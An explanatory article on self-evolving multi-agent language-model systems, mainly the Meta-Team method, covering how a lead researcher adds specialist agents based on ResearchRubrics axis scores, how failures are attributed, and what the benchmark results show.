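# Self-evolving multi-agent systems that add specialist agents where their evaluation scores are weak

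## Lead agents, specialists and scoring by axis

A self-evolving multi-agent system is a team of language-model agents that changes its own instructions, tools or membership based on past results, usually without changing the underlying model. For example, one agent might write long research reports while a grader scores each report on several aspects of quality. After twenty reports, the scores for coverage and clarity are respectable, but the agent keeps losing points on citations because some claims have no source and some links lead to pages that do not support the sentences they accompany. Without an engineer suggesting it, the agent reviews the scores, writes a job description for a second agent that only checks citations, and sends every later draft to that agent before submitting it.

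Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". For example, the model requests a web search, reads the results, chooses the next step and continues until it has an answer. The lead agent receives the task, may call on other agents, and submits the final answer. A specialist has a narrow role, its own instructions and its own context, which is the text available to the model while it works.

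The scaffold is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour, including instructions, tools, memory and rules for working with other agents. Changing it can matter as much as changing the model. In the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, Meituan's LongCat team (2026) ran one model in two scaffolds on a benchmark of research reports. The model scored 60.33 out of 100 with a plain loop of searching and then writing, and 71.90 with a scaffold of planners, parallel researchers and editors. A newer model scored 79.83 in the second scaffold. The team did not equalise the computing effort between the two scaffolds, so some of the gain from changing the scaffold may come from doing more work per report.

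### A second agent or a longer instruction

A simple remedy for bad citations is to add an instruction telling the agent to check every source before it finishes. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had been sceptical of multi-agent systems because he thought one carefully written prompt to a strong model was usually enough to produce something useful. He changed his mind after reading Anthropic's account. However, Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) acknowledges that single agents handle most business workflows effectively.

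A separate agent can start with only the context it needs. By the time a lone agent has finished a draft, its context holds every page it opened and every line of inquiry it dropped. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes the same build-up in long programming sessions, where it slows the model's responses and raises costs. A separate citation checker can start with only the draft and the links. It can also have its own step budget, whereas a lone agent that uses all its steps on searching has none left for checking.

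A separate checker is also more independent. It doesn't see the writer's reasoning, so it has less reason to read a source the way the writer did, though two agents running on the same model may well share blind spots. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described first trying better prompts and a better scaffold, which improved Claude's coding and interface design a good deal and then stopped helping. The engineer then split the work between one agent that generates and another that evaluates, and the evaluator was reliable only once it had explicit criteria to grade against.

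A drawback of delegating to specialists is that the lead agent has to put what it wants into words, and whatever it leaves out is lost. In early versions of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent could write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One helper then looked into the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Some early versions created 50 helpers for a simple question. Results can also degrade on the way back to the lead agent when one agent summarises another's summary, so Anthropic suggests having helpers save their work to files and pass along only a reference.

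Multi-agent systems are also expensive. Anthropic reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for) as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about fifteen times as many as a chat.

That token use makes the best-known evidence for teams hard to interpret. On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as its helpers beat Claude Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. But by the figures above, a typical team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a lone agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic found that token use by itself explained 80% of the variation in performance. Teams may therefore win mostly because they are a practical way to use more tokens.

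The LongCat team came closer to separating the two. It gave one researcher the complete plan for a report and the combined tool allowance of all the section researchers, up to a cap, and had it write everything in a single context. On a subset of the benchmark's questions, the lone researcher scored 78.49, against 79.14 for researchers working in separate contexts. The gap was wider on another benchmark, DeepResearchBench II, at 45.64 against 48.68. Removing the editing stage, the closest thing in the team's system to a checker that reads a finished draft, lowered scores by 1.14 points on the first benchmark and 0.08 on the second. But on a different selection of questions from the first benchmark, one pass by the same editor slightly lowered the score, from 85.91 to 85.66. The team graded each report only once in the first of these studies, so differences of a point or less could easily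 be luck.

A fresh context probably helps somewhat, and more on some kinds of task than others, but nothing here suggests that adding an agent raises scores by tens of points when a single agent has a similar budget.

### A team that people designed

Anthropic's research system is a useful reference point because engineers chose its structure. When a question arrives, the lead agent makes a plan and saves it to memory so that the plan isn't lost when the system cuts off context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents and gives each one a part of the question. Its instructions include rough rules on effort: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. The subagents search in parallel and return their findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides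 whether to create more subagents. When it has enough, it passes the findings to a CitationAgent, which uses the documents and the report to work out where each citation belongs.

For each question, the lead agent decides how many subagents to create and what to tell them, and those subagents disappear when the question is answered. The CitationAgent is there for every report because people decided to include it. In self-evolving systems, agents make this kind of decision too. They change the roster, the list of agents that the system can call on, and the change carries over to later tasks.

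The engineers looked for weaknesses much as in the opening example. They began with about 20 realistic queries, and a language model judge scored each output on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and efficient use of tools. Human testers caught problems the judge missed, such as agents repeatedly choosing content farms (pages built to rank well in search engines) over academic papers and expert blogs.

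The engineers responded by adding advice on source quality to the prompts, not by creating a source-quality agent. They did use a separate agent for citations, but Anthropic gives no figure for what this CitationAgent contributes, so we can't tell from its account which weaknesses are better fixed by changing prompts and which by adding an agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the general advice to start with the simplest arrangement that could work and watch where it falls short.

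By then, Anthropic was also using models for a little of the repair work, to improve the scaffold of prompts and tool descriptions but not yet the team of agents. Given a prompt and an example of it failing, Claude 4 models could often diagnose the fault and suggest a better prompt. The engineers built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

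### ResearchRubrics and its six axes

A system that adds agents where it is weak needs scores that show where it is weak, which a single score for a whole report cannot do. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that can supply such scores in *ResearchRubrics*. Most of them worked at Scale AI, which produces training and test data for AI models. The benchmark has 101 prompts of the kind that people give to research tools, from consumer questions to historical analysis. Each has its own rubric of 20 to 43 weighted criteria, for a total of 2,593 across the benchmark.

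People wrote all the criteria. One expert drafted a prompt and its rubric, a second criticised the draft until the two agreed, and a third made final adjustments. The work took about 2,800 hours in total. "Expert" here means someone with a strong science or engineering background who is good at designing tasks, not a specialist in each subject.

Every criterion belongs to one of six axes:

- Explicit requirements: does the report cover what the prompt asks for, and correctly? (27.7% of criteria)
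- Implicit requirements: does it cover what an informed reader would expect without asking, such as the side effects of a medical treatment? (39.4%)
- Synthesis: does it connect its sources and draw conclusions from them, or merely list facts? (15.8%)
- Use of references: are the citations specific and relevant, and do they support the claims? (3.5%)
- Communication: are the organisation, clarity and tone right for the audience? (7.8%)
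- Instruction following: does it respect constraints such as a format or a topic to avoid? (5.8%)

The criteria are spread very unevenly across the six axes. Implicit requirements account for about 1,020 criteria, while use of references accounts for about 90, fewer than one per prompt. The average prompt has criteria for 4.74 axes, so many reports have no criteria for at least one axis.

Weights run from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, in the sense that a report without them is fundamentally flawed, and smaller positive weights mark desirable extras. Negative weights attach to faults, and a report that commits the fault loses points. For each criterion *i*, with weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, the judge model returns a verdict *m<sub>i</sub>* of 1 for satisfied, 0.5 for partially satisfied or 0 for not satisfied. The score for a task is

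$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The numerator includes the penalties, while the denominator sums only the positive weights, which is the most a report could earn. This is ternary grading, whereas binary grading counts a partially satisfied criterion as not satisfied.

The later conference version of the paper (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three criteria for a prompt asking whether social media has done society more good than harm. A report gains 5 points for naming at least five areas of social life and 3 for mentioning a law or policy response, and loses 4 for making blanket statements without citations, especially about mental health. If a report satisfies the first criterion, fails the second and partly commits the fault in the third, ternary grading deducts half the penalty and gives 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of a possible 8, or 37.5%.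 Binary grading deducts nothing for the partial fault and gives 5 out of 8, or 62.5%.

The supposedly stricter binary scheme produces the higher score here only because the partial verdict applied to a fault. Across the whole benchmark, binary scores are lower.

In the same example, if a citation checker finds the unsupported statements and the lead agent adds sources for them, the ternary score rises from 37.5% to 62.5%. If a different specialist instead notices that the report has no policy passage and the lead agent adds one, the ternary score rises from 37.5% to 75%. Under binary grading, the citation checker's work doesn't change the score, because the penalty had already disappeared. How much the system credits a specialist for the same useful work therefore depends on the weights and the grading scheme.

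### How well judge models agree with people

Human grading is too slow when every new system must be checked against 2,593 criteria, so a judge model does the grading. Sharma and colleagues tested three judges against nine human experts on 303 reports and measured agreement with macro F1. For a verdict such as "satisfied", F1 combines precision (the fraction of the judge's "satisfied" verdicts that the experts shared) with recall (the fraction of the experts' "satisfied" verdicts that the judge reproduced). Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict, and 1 means perfect agreement.

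The judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 under binary grading but between 0.53 and 0.57 under ternary grading, so people and models disagree most about the middle verdict. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest single score, and later users of the benchmark have often kept it as the judge.

Agreement also depends on the wording of the criteria. In *ResearchRubrics*, adding short examples in brackets raised it slightly, from 0.733 to 0.760 in one case. Having a language model rewrite the criteria in more detail lowered it from 0.760 to 0.564 for the same reports, presumably because the rewriting changed what the criteria meant. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) similarly reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judge models agree more with one another but not with people, so agreement among judges is poor evidence that a score is right.

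The judge and expert disagreed slightly more on criteria about references and synthesis than on the others, relative to the number of criteria of each type. The judge may struggle with references because the grading prompt restricts it to the report's contents. It can check that a sentence has a citation and that the citation looks apt, but it does not open the page. A report could therefore pass with a plausible link to a page that doesn't support the sentence, and a verifier that removed the link might lower the score.

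Longer reports in the study tended to score higher, with correlations between length and score of roughly 0.2 to 0.28 for two of the three systems. Part of this is legitimate, since a longer report has room to meet more criteria. But a new specialist can also raise a score just by making the lead agent write more.

### Newer scores, and where the points are

In November 2025, Google's Gemini Deep Research scored highest of the systems Sharma and colleagues tested, with 67.7% under ternary grading and 61.5% under binary grading. OpenAI's equivalent scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. In September 2026, the LongCat team published results for its own system and three commercial ones, which ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all four systems with binary verdicts.

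| Axis | Share of criteria | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude | LongCat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirements | 27.7% | 76.36 | 83.57 | 79.64 | 86.97 |
| Implicit requirements | 39.4% | 60.25 | 70.36 | 70.57 | 79.52 |
| Synthesis | 15.8% | 60.41 | 69.14 | 70.29 | 78.92 |
| Use of references | 3.5% | 32.71 | 64.43 | 67.27 | 65.00 |
| Communication | 7.8% | 59.64 | 64.24 | 53.33 | 60.00 |
| Instruction following | 5.8% | 62.39 | 74.47 | 74.22 | 66.27 |
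| Overall | 100% | 64.92 | 74.21 | 72.91 | 79.83 |

The comparison is imperfect because only LongCat's scores are certain to cover all 101 tasks, and because the team took Claude's overall score from an outside source and could not check it task by task.

Tools and scaffold also clearly account for a lot of the difference in scores. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training small research agents, tested several strong models with one shared set of search tools. Kimi K3 scored 58.0 on the same benchmark and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.5, far below the commercial products in the table. The products use different models, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure any one factor.

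As the table shows, a system choosing its next specialist may be losing the most points on an axis other than its lowest-scoring one. LongCat scores lowest on communication, at 60, and almost 80 on implicit requirements, but implicit requirements make up two fifths of the criteria. If criteria carry about the same weight on every axis, multiplying each axis's shortfall from 100 by its share of the criteria gives a rough count of the points lost. LongCat loses about 8 points on implicit requirements, 3 on communication and just over 1 on references. Its estimated losses on all six axes add up to about 21 points, close to its true shortfall of 20.2. Even Gemini, which scores only 32.71 on references, loses about 2.4 points there, compared with nearly 16 on implicit requirements.

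Sharma and colleagues also reported which axis contributes the most failed criteria in an average task. For all three systems they tested, it was implicit requirements, at 45% to 49% of failures. This measure too has limited diagnostic value, because implicit requirements make up 39.4% of the criteria and would account for a large share of the failures even if the systems were equally good on every axis.

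A team that wants a higher total should therefore work on implicit requirements first. If its users care about trusting the citations, it might reasonably build the citation checker anyway, even though that will barely raise the total. The choice depends on the team's priorities, which the axis scores don't measure, and the scores are also noisy on a small set of tasks. Meta-Team, a 2026 system whose lead researcher starts alone and can recruit other agents, still has to act on scores along these six axes.

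## Meta-Team: how a lead researcher adds a specialist

In Meta-Team, agents review each task after finishing it and then edit their own instructions, their notes on one another and the team's membership. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on six benchmarks. On five of them, the team starts with three or four agents whose roles people chose. On the sixth, ResearchRubrics, it wasn't obvious in advance which specialists would be most useful, so the team starts with only a lead researcher, which can search the web, fetch pages, and read and write files.

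The lead researcher can add a specialist if reflection, the review after a task, shows a persistent weakness on one axis. Hao and colleagues give three examples: a citation verifier if citation scores are low, a requirement tracker if reports often miss explicit requirements, and a report writer if synthesis and communication are weak. None of the three targets implicit requirements, the axis on which current research tools lose the most points.

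The lead researcher learns from 20 of the benchmark's 101 questions, and the other 81 are held out. Every agent runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude Opus 4.6 grades the reports. In the project's public code, *Meta-Team*, by the GitHub user zz-haooo, the team first evolves on about 20 tasks, a script then saves it, and the saved team attempts the held-out tasks without further changes.

### One pass through the loop

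During the first of these stages, the system takes the questions one at a time and goes through the same steps for each:

1. The lead agent, which the paper calls the chairman, looks up which agents are available, starts the ones it wants and submits an answer.
2. An evaluator scores the answer. The system stores the question, the record of the run and the score together.
3. Each agent that took part reviews its own work and may edit its own instructions (agent level).
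4. Each pair of agents that exchanged messages reviews the exchange and updates its notes (interaction level).
5. The chairman reviews the team as a whole and may add a role, remove one or rewrite the constitution, the rules that every agent reads (team level).
6. If the team asks for a retry and has budget left, it attempts the same question again with the changes in place. The system then saves the changed team, which goes on to the next question.

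Before the reviews begin, every active agent receives the final answer, the evaluator's verdict, a diagnosis of the error, and records of the agents' actions and communication with each other. Each level of review has its own questions and tools, and is limited to 50 steps and 5 to 15 minutes.

| Level | Questions | Tools | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | What did I do well? Where did I go wrong? What was inefficient? What would I do differently? | `update_prompt_patch`, `update_skill` | The agent's own instructions and skills |
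| Interaction | Which patterns in our messages mattered? How reliable is this teammate, and what are its strengths, weaknesses and style? | `update_teammate_profile`, `update_correlation` | Profiles of teammates and notes on working with them |
| Team | Is the team the right size? Did some work lack verification? Did any agent have too little to do? Where did the work stall? | `suggest_team_improvement`, `apply_reflection` | The roster and the constitution |

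The agent-level prompt calls for lessons that apply to other tasks, not fixes for the one just finished. If an agent's output may have caused problems later in the run, the agent can message the teammates involved to check.

Any agent can suggest a team-level change to the chairman with `suggest_team_improvement`, but the chairman decides whether to make it and applies it with `apply_reflection`. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026), which builds a research framework called AGORA on Meta-Team's public code, also says that only the chairman proposes and applies changes to the team, while the other agents can only make suggestions.

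None of the team-level questions mentions an evaluation axis. The question about verification could easily lead to a citation verifier, but no question leads as directly to a requirement tracker. The model has to connect a low score on an axis to a missing role by reading the feedback.

A lead researcher working alone cannot use most of this process. It has no teammate to ask at the agent level and no pair of agents to review at the interaction level, and as chairman it receives only its own suggestions. It therefore adds the first specialist based only on its review of its own work.

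### The files that define an agent

Each agent is a folder of text files. `prompt.md` describes its role, and `config.yaml` specifies its model and the tools it may use. An `evolution` subfolder holds what later reviews add, such as corrections to the agent's behaviour and profiles of its teammates. Skills, which are longer instructions for particular jobs, have their own files. To keep its context short, the agent normally sees only each skill's name and description and opens the full text when needed.

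The chairman adds a specialist by writing a new folder, which requires no programming or training. In AGORA, by Hwang and colleagues, agents propose a new role by putting a configuration and a prompt in a new folder, and propose removing a role by marking its configuration as deleted.

A new folder adds a specialist, such as a citation verifier, to the roster, but the specialist can't improve a report unless the chairman uses it. On the next question, the chairman still has to list the available agents, start the specialist and send it a task. The specialist receives messages in its mailbox and waits between them.

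Because new roles are easy to write, teams can grow quickly. In preliminary runs of AGORA without a limit, teams grew from six roles to as many as 17. Hwang and colleagues then capped additions and removals at two per round.

### What counts as persistent

Hao and colleagues let the model decide whether a weakness is "persistent". They don't specify how low a score must be, how many reports it must affect, or how it should compare with the scores on other axes.

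Twenty questions provide little evidence on some axes. An average set of 20 would contain about 142 criteria on explicit requirements but only about 18 on references. If the lead researcher fails two of its first three criteria on references, it may have a real weakness or it may have been unlucky, and neither it nor a person could tell which from those three verdicts.

The paper is also unclear about how much history each review can use. Its general definition of self-evolution lets each update draw on every task so far, but in the pseudocode for Meta-Team, each review receives only the latest record and score. Taken literally, the pseudocode lets the lead researcher recognise a weakness as persistent only if an earlier review left a trace of it, such as a correction in its own instructions.

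The model has to identify the weakness and choose how to fix it. The procedure doesn't require it to try a new instruction before creating a specialist, so the lead researcher could create a citation verifier after one bad report. Still, it would be natural to try the instruction first and create a specialist only if that fails, because the agent-level review comes first.

A model that reads the feedback can distinguish a report with no citations from one with plausible citations to the wrong pages, and these faults may need different remedies. A fixed rule would treat them the same if, for example, it allowed a new role only after the lead researcher had failed half of at least ten criteria on one axis and an added instruction had not helped. But a fixed rule would be easier to audit. Nobody can predict when the model will act, and two runs on the same questions could produce different teams.

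### Checks before a change is saved

Before saving an update, Meta-Team checks that the roles are consistent, the tools are available, the format is valid and the change fits the budget. These checks would reject a citation verifier whose configuration names a tool that doesn't exist, but would accept a working one that makes reports worse.

A reader could take one passage in the paper to mean that Meta-Team applies a stronger test, checking how each change performs and rejecting the ones that fail. To create the unevolved team for comparison, Hao and colleagues ran the starting team with reflection and "the commit gate" disabled. In practice, they write, this meant switching off the three levels of analysis and skipping "the verifier call".

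The rest of the paper gives little support for that reading. It describes no comparison between the old team and the new one, no tasks set aside for one, and no minimum score for keeping a change. The pseudocode saves the changed team at the end of every pass, whether or not a retry went well. Elsewhere, Hao and colleagues describe "verifier scores" as one kind of feedback on a finished task, so the verifier call may just be the grading step.

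The costs also suggest that Meta-Team doesn't test whether a new role helps. Evolving the team on ResearchRubrics added $25 to the cost of running the 20 questions, or $1.25 per question. Running the finished team three times on each of the 81 held-out questions cost $221, or about 91 cents per report. Even if the reviews had cost nothing, $1.25 would have paid for little more than one extra report per question, which is far too few to tell whether a new role helps. Hwang and colleagues, who worked with the code, report that Meta-Team applies changes immediately without checking them on held-out data, and they added their own performance gate.

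So "the commit gate" probably refers to the four checks, perhaps together with the grading. If the team asks for a retry, the result gives some information about performance, but only on the question that prompted the change. Otherwise, a harmful specialist stays on the roster until the chairman notices the harm in a later review and removes the specialist.

### Why the agents compare notes

The record of a failed run can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Several earlier methods gave the whole record to one analyser, a language model that looks for the cause. Hao and colleagues object that one model then has to make sense of everything again, which is the problem that led people to divide the work in the first place. A separate analyser could read each agent's part of the record, but then no analyser could trace how one agent's output misled another. In Meta-Team, each agent keeps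 its own part of the record and exchanges short findings with the others. The paper calls these three schemes global, local and collaborative.

The paper also gives a small mathematical argument for the collaborative scheme. Suppose a record of length *L* contains a number of clues to the cause of a failure. Agent *i*'s part has length *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* and contains *s<sub>i</sub>* of the clues, for a total of *S* across all the agents. Another *B* clues lie between the agents and show up only when someone compares their parts. An analyser reading a text of length *ℓ* picks up a fraction *ρ(ℓ)* of the clues available. The evidence *V* that each scheme recovers is then

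$$V_{\text{global}} = \rho(L)\,(S + B)$$

$$V_{\text{local}} = \sum_i \rho(\ell_i)\, s_i$$

$$V_{\text{collab}} = \sum_i \rho(\ell_i)\, s_i + \rho(\ell^*)\, B$$

where *ℓ\** is the length of the longest single part plus a teammate's brief summary.

The ranking can change with the length of the run. In an invented example, three agents have two clues each in their own parts and another four clues lie between them, so *S* is 6 and *B* is 4. In a short run, an analyser might find 90% of the clues when reading one part and 80% when reading the whole record. The global scheme then recovers 8 clues, the local scheme 5.4, and the collaborative scheme 9 if the summary is short enough to ignore. In a long run, the two fractions might fall to 70% and 30%. The global scheme then recovers 3 clues, fewer than the local scheme's 4.2, and the collaborative scheme recovers 7.

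The argument has two stated assumptions: (1) each agent's part is much shorter than the whole record and reveals none of the clues in *B*, and (2) the fraction *ρ* never rises as the text gets longer. The second fits a good deal of evidence that models use long contexts less well than short ones.

These assumptions almost guarantee that the collaborative scheme comes out ahead, because its formula combines the short parts of the local scheme with all the shared clues of the global one. The formula includes a loss for length but none for summarising. An agent that doesn't realise a detail matters may leave it out of its summary, and a teammate can't recover it from the summary.

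The assumption that the parts are short is also doubtful for small teams. Hao and colleagues prove that the global scheme eventually falls behind the local one by letting the whole record grow while the parts stay short, which is only possible if the team keeps gaining members. In a team of four, the longest part is at least a quarter of the record. The proof also requires *ρ* to fall towards zero as the record gets very long, a stronger condition than never rising.

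The argument shows no advantage for a lead researcher working alone. With only one part, *ℓ*<sub>1</sub> equals *L* and *B* is zero, so all three formulas reduce to *ρ(L)S*. Comparing notes can help Meta-Team diagnose problems only once it has a second agent, so it can't help the lead researcher decide whether to create that agent.

### A test on 220 failed runs

Hao and colleagues tested the three schemes on TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Seeing the Whole Elephant*). Of these, 85 came from Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, and 91 came from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists. The other 44, a fifth of the total, came from SWE-Agent, which is a single programming agent and not a team in the ordinary sense. The benchmark counts its planning and tool-use modules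 as separate components.

Three people experienced in debugging such systems labelled each run with its decisive step, the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, and the component that acted at that step. If a later component was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they blamed the later component. They first worked separately, and their agreement was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then settled the uncertain cases by discussion.

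The task is hard for models too. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o the complete record, tools for navigating it, and either the correct answer to the agents' task or its software test results. GPT-4o named the right component in 65.9% of runs and the right step in only 30.3%. Without the answer or test results, accuracy fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. Accuracy was lower still, at about 54% and 17%, when the model had the answer but could see only what each agent wrote, not what it had read or how the system was set up. This last result supports keeping each agent's full context for the review, as Meta-Team does.

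All the analysers in the comparison of schemes used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The global scheme gave the model the whole record in a single call. In the local scheme, one analyser per agent reported whether its agent had erred, at which step, and how confident it was, and the scheme accepted the most confident report of an error. In the collaborative scheme, the analysers also posted summaries, read one another's, re-examined their own parts and voted. Each vote counted in proportion to the analyser's confidence, and counted double if the analyser disagreed with "the global verdict" and had supporting evidence from its own part.

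On the 106 records of up to 128,000 tokens, the global scheme beat the local one. On the 114 longer records, its performance dropped sharply, and it fell behind the local scheme at naming both the agent and the step. The collaborative scheme did best in both groups. Every record fit within the model's million-token limit, so cut-off text didn't cause the global scheme's drop.

This is reasonable evidence that a single reading of a very long record works badly. It doesn't show that the reversal happens at 128,000 tokens, which is just where Hao and colleagues split the records into two groups. The long records may also come from a different mix of systems and tasks than the short ones.

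The evidence that analysers do better when they collaborate is weaker, because the collaborative scheme used several calls per run and the global scheme used one. A single analyser can also make several calls. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o did somewhat better when it could open the record piece by piece than when it received everything at once, with 65.9% against 62.2% for components and 30.3% against 28.1% for steps. The comparison of schemes did not include such an analyser. The voting rule also suggests that the collaborating analysers could see the global scheme's answer. If so, some of their advantage may come from combining two methods.

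Requiring a single correct label may be too strict. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark of failures with ambiguous causes, which includes several expert perspectives and the annotators' reasons for each attribution.

A more basic problem for a system that adds specialists is that every label in TraceElephant names an existing component, so "the team needed a citation verifier" can never be the correct answer. If a lone researcher cites the wrong page, the label names the researcher, or the verifier if the team has one that missed the mistake. A scheme that does well on the benchmark is good at finding where a run went wrong, but the chairman still has to judge whether another agent would have prevented the error.

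### A mistake that led to a new rule

The paper's worked example comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. The task is to find which book someone read most slowly, in words per day, using a spreadsheet of the books they read in 2022 with start and end dates. The correct answer is *Out of the Silent Planet*.

The team had four agents. A Planner, acting as chairman, asked a FileAnalyzer to work out the number of days for each book, a WebSearcher to look up the word counts and a Summarizer to put the answer together. For some lesser-known books, the WebSearcher found only estimated word counts and passed them on without marking them as estimates. The Planner treated all the counts as exact. The estimate for the correct book was too high, which made it seem that the reader had read it faster than they did, so the team chose a different book.

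To see how little it takes, suppose a 60,000-word book took 60 days, for a pace of 1,000 words a day, and the next slowest book went at 1,200. An estimate of 90,000 words would raise the first book's pace to 1,500 and change the answer. (These figures are invented.)

After the run, the agents learned the correct answer. Hao and colleagues write that the agent-level reviews couldn't locate the fault, because each agent had acted sensibly given what it knew. At the interaction level, the Planner noticed that the correct book should have had the lowest pace but didn't. It traced this to a suspiciously high word count and asked the WebSearcher, which confirmed that the count was an estimate. The two agents recorded a note about the problem. At the team level, the Planner added a rule to the constitution requiring agents to label any value they look up with its source and a confidence level, and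 to recheck low-confidence values before using them in an important calculation.

The Planner could have created a fact-checking agent instead. A rule seems the better choice, because the WebSearcher already had the missing information and only had to pass it on. A fact-checker would have required more computation for every question, and it might have found the same estimates. But Hao and colleagues give no general principle for choosing between adding a rule and adding an agent. They also overstate the result when they write that the failure "cannot recur", because the rule is an instruction that agents may sometimes ignore.

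The example also depends heavily on the Planner having the correct answer, because it worked backwards from one book that should have come last but didn't. A research report has no single correct answer, so the lead researcher on ResearchRubrics has to start from the grader's view that, say, the citations are weak, which many different mistakes could have caused.

### An illustration: from weak citations to a new role

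The following example is an illustration. It follows the loop described above, but the questions, scores and files are invented.

The lead researcher's first question is about heat pumps in old houses. The rubric has two criteria on references, and the report fails one because an efficiency figure has no source. In its agent-level review, the lead researcher adds a line to its own instructions telling it to give every figure a source before submitting. It has no teammates, so there is no interaction-level review. At the team level, it sees no need for another agent.

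The second question has no criteria on references. The third has one, and the report passes. The fourth question is about the cost of building the Panama Canal. Every figure in the report now has a link, but the report fails both criteria on references because two of the cited pages appear to be about something else. The lead researcher checks its record and finds that it opened the right pages early on but attached the wrong links about 30 steps later, while writing.

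It has now failed three of five criteria on references, and the line it added after the first report is still in its instructions. It could rewrite the line or decide that five criteria are too few to worry about. Instead it answers yes to the team-level question about work that lacked verification and decides that the checking needs a fresh context. It calls `apply_reflection` to create a folder named `citation_verifier`, with this prompt:

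> You will receive a draft report. For each claim with a citation, open the cited page and look for a passage that supports the claim. List the claims that have no support and suggest a better source if you can find one. Do not rewrite the draft.

The configuration file gives the new agent the same model as the lead researcher and two tools, one for reading files and one called `open_link`. The system has no tool called `open_link`, so the change fails the check on tools. The lead researcher replaces the name with `web_fetch`, and the change passes all four checks. The system saves the new team before trying it on any reports.

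For the fifth question, the lead researcher finds the citation verifier on the roster, saves its draft to a file, starts the verifier and sends it the file's name. The verifier opens 22 links and reports three unsupported claims. The lead researcher finds new sources for two of them, deletes the third and submits the report.

The score for that report is the first evidence of whether the new role is worth having, but it is weak evidence because the question is different from the earlier ones. If the question's rubric has no criteria on references, the verifier's work may not affect the score.

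The interaction-level review now has a pair of agents to examine. The citation verifier tells the lead researcher that it spent much of its time on minor claims because nothing in the draft showed which ones mattered, and the lead researcher notes that it should mark the important claims in future drafts. The verifier stays on the roster for the sixth question and, unless a later review removes it, for the 81 held-out questions.

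## Meta-Team: what the results show about added specialists

On the 81 held-out questions of ResearchRubrics, the team that grew out of a single lead researcher scored 55.8 out of 100, compared with 49.5 for the original lead researcher alone. A good part of that 6.3-point gain probably has nothing to do with specialists.

### Results on all six benchmarks

Hao and colleagues had Meta-Team learn from about 20 tasks per benchmark, or per subset where they tested two subsets of a benchmark. Every system they compared used the same model, and each score averages three attempts at every held-out task. Besides GAIA and ResearchRubrics, the benchmarks cover changes to real software projects (SWE-bench Pro and BeyondSWE), work in large codebases (LoCoBench) and office tasks involving email, calendars and spreadsheets (LOCA-Bench).

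The last column below compares Meta-Team with the unevolved team. A p-value under 0.05 means that a gap at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

| Benchmark | Held-out tasks | Single agent | Unevolved team | Meta-Team | Gain over unevolved team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, Ansible | 76 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 53.9 | 13.1 (p < 0.05) |
| SWE-bench Pro, Qutebrowser | 71 | 62.7 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 5.2 (not significant) |
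| BeyondSWE, DepMigrate | 158 | 43.5 | 37.6 | 45.6 | 8.0 (p < 0.05) |
| BeyondSWE, CrossRepo | 180 | 41.7 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 2.9 (not significant) |
| LOCA-Bench | 240 | 78.3 | 82.1 | 87.9 | 5.8 (p < 0.001) |
| GAIA | 100 | 70.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 2.6 (not significant) |
| LoCoBench, new features | 80 | 64.5 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 9.5 (p < 0.001) |
| LoCoBench, refactoring | 80 | 62.0 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 6.1 (p < 0.01) |
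| ResearchRubrics | 81 | 43.9 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 6.3 (p < 0.001) |
| Average | | 56.8 | 56.1 | 62.7 | 6.6 |

The hand-designed teams scored below a single agent on six of the nine rows, so some of the improvement from evolution came from repairing a poor starting point. On DepMigrate, for instance, Meta-Team scored 8.0 points above the unevolved team but only 2.1 points above the single agent. Hao and colleagues tested their gains for significance against the unevolved team and against MASFly, an earlier method for evolving teams, but not against the single agent, so we can't tell whether the 2.1-point margin is more than chance.

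The finding that Meta-Team improves on its starting team has held up reasonably well. Hao and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with GPT-5.5, and Meta-Team again beat both the unevolved team and MASFly on all three benchmarks tested, including ResearchRubrics.

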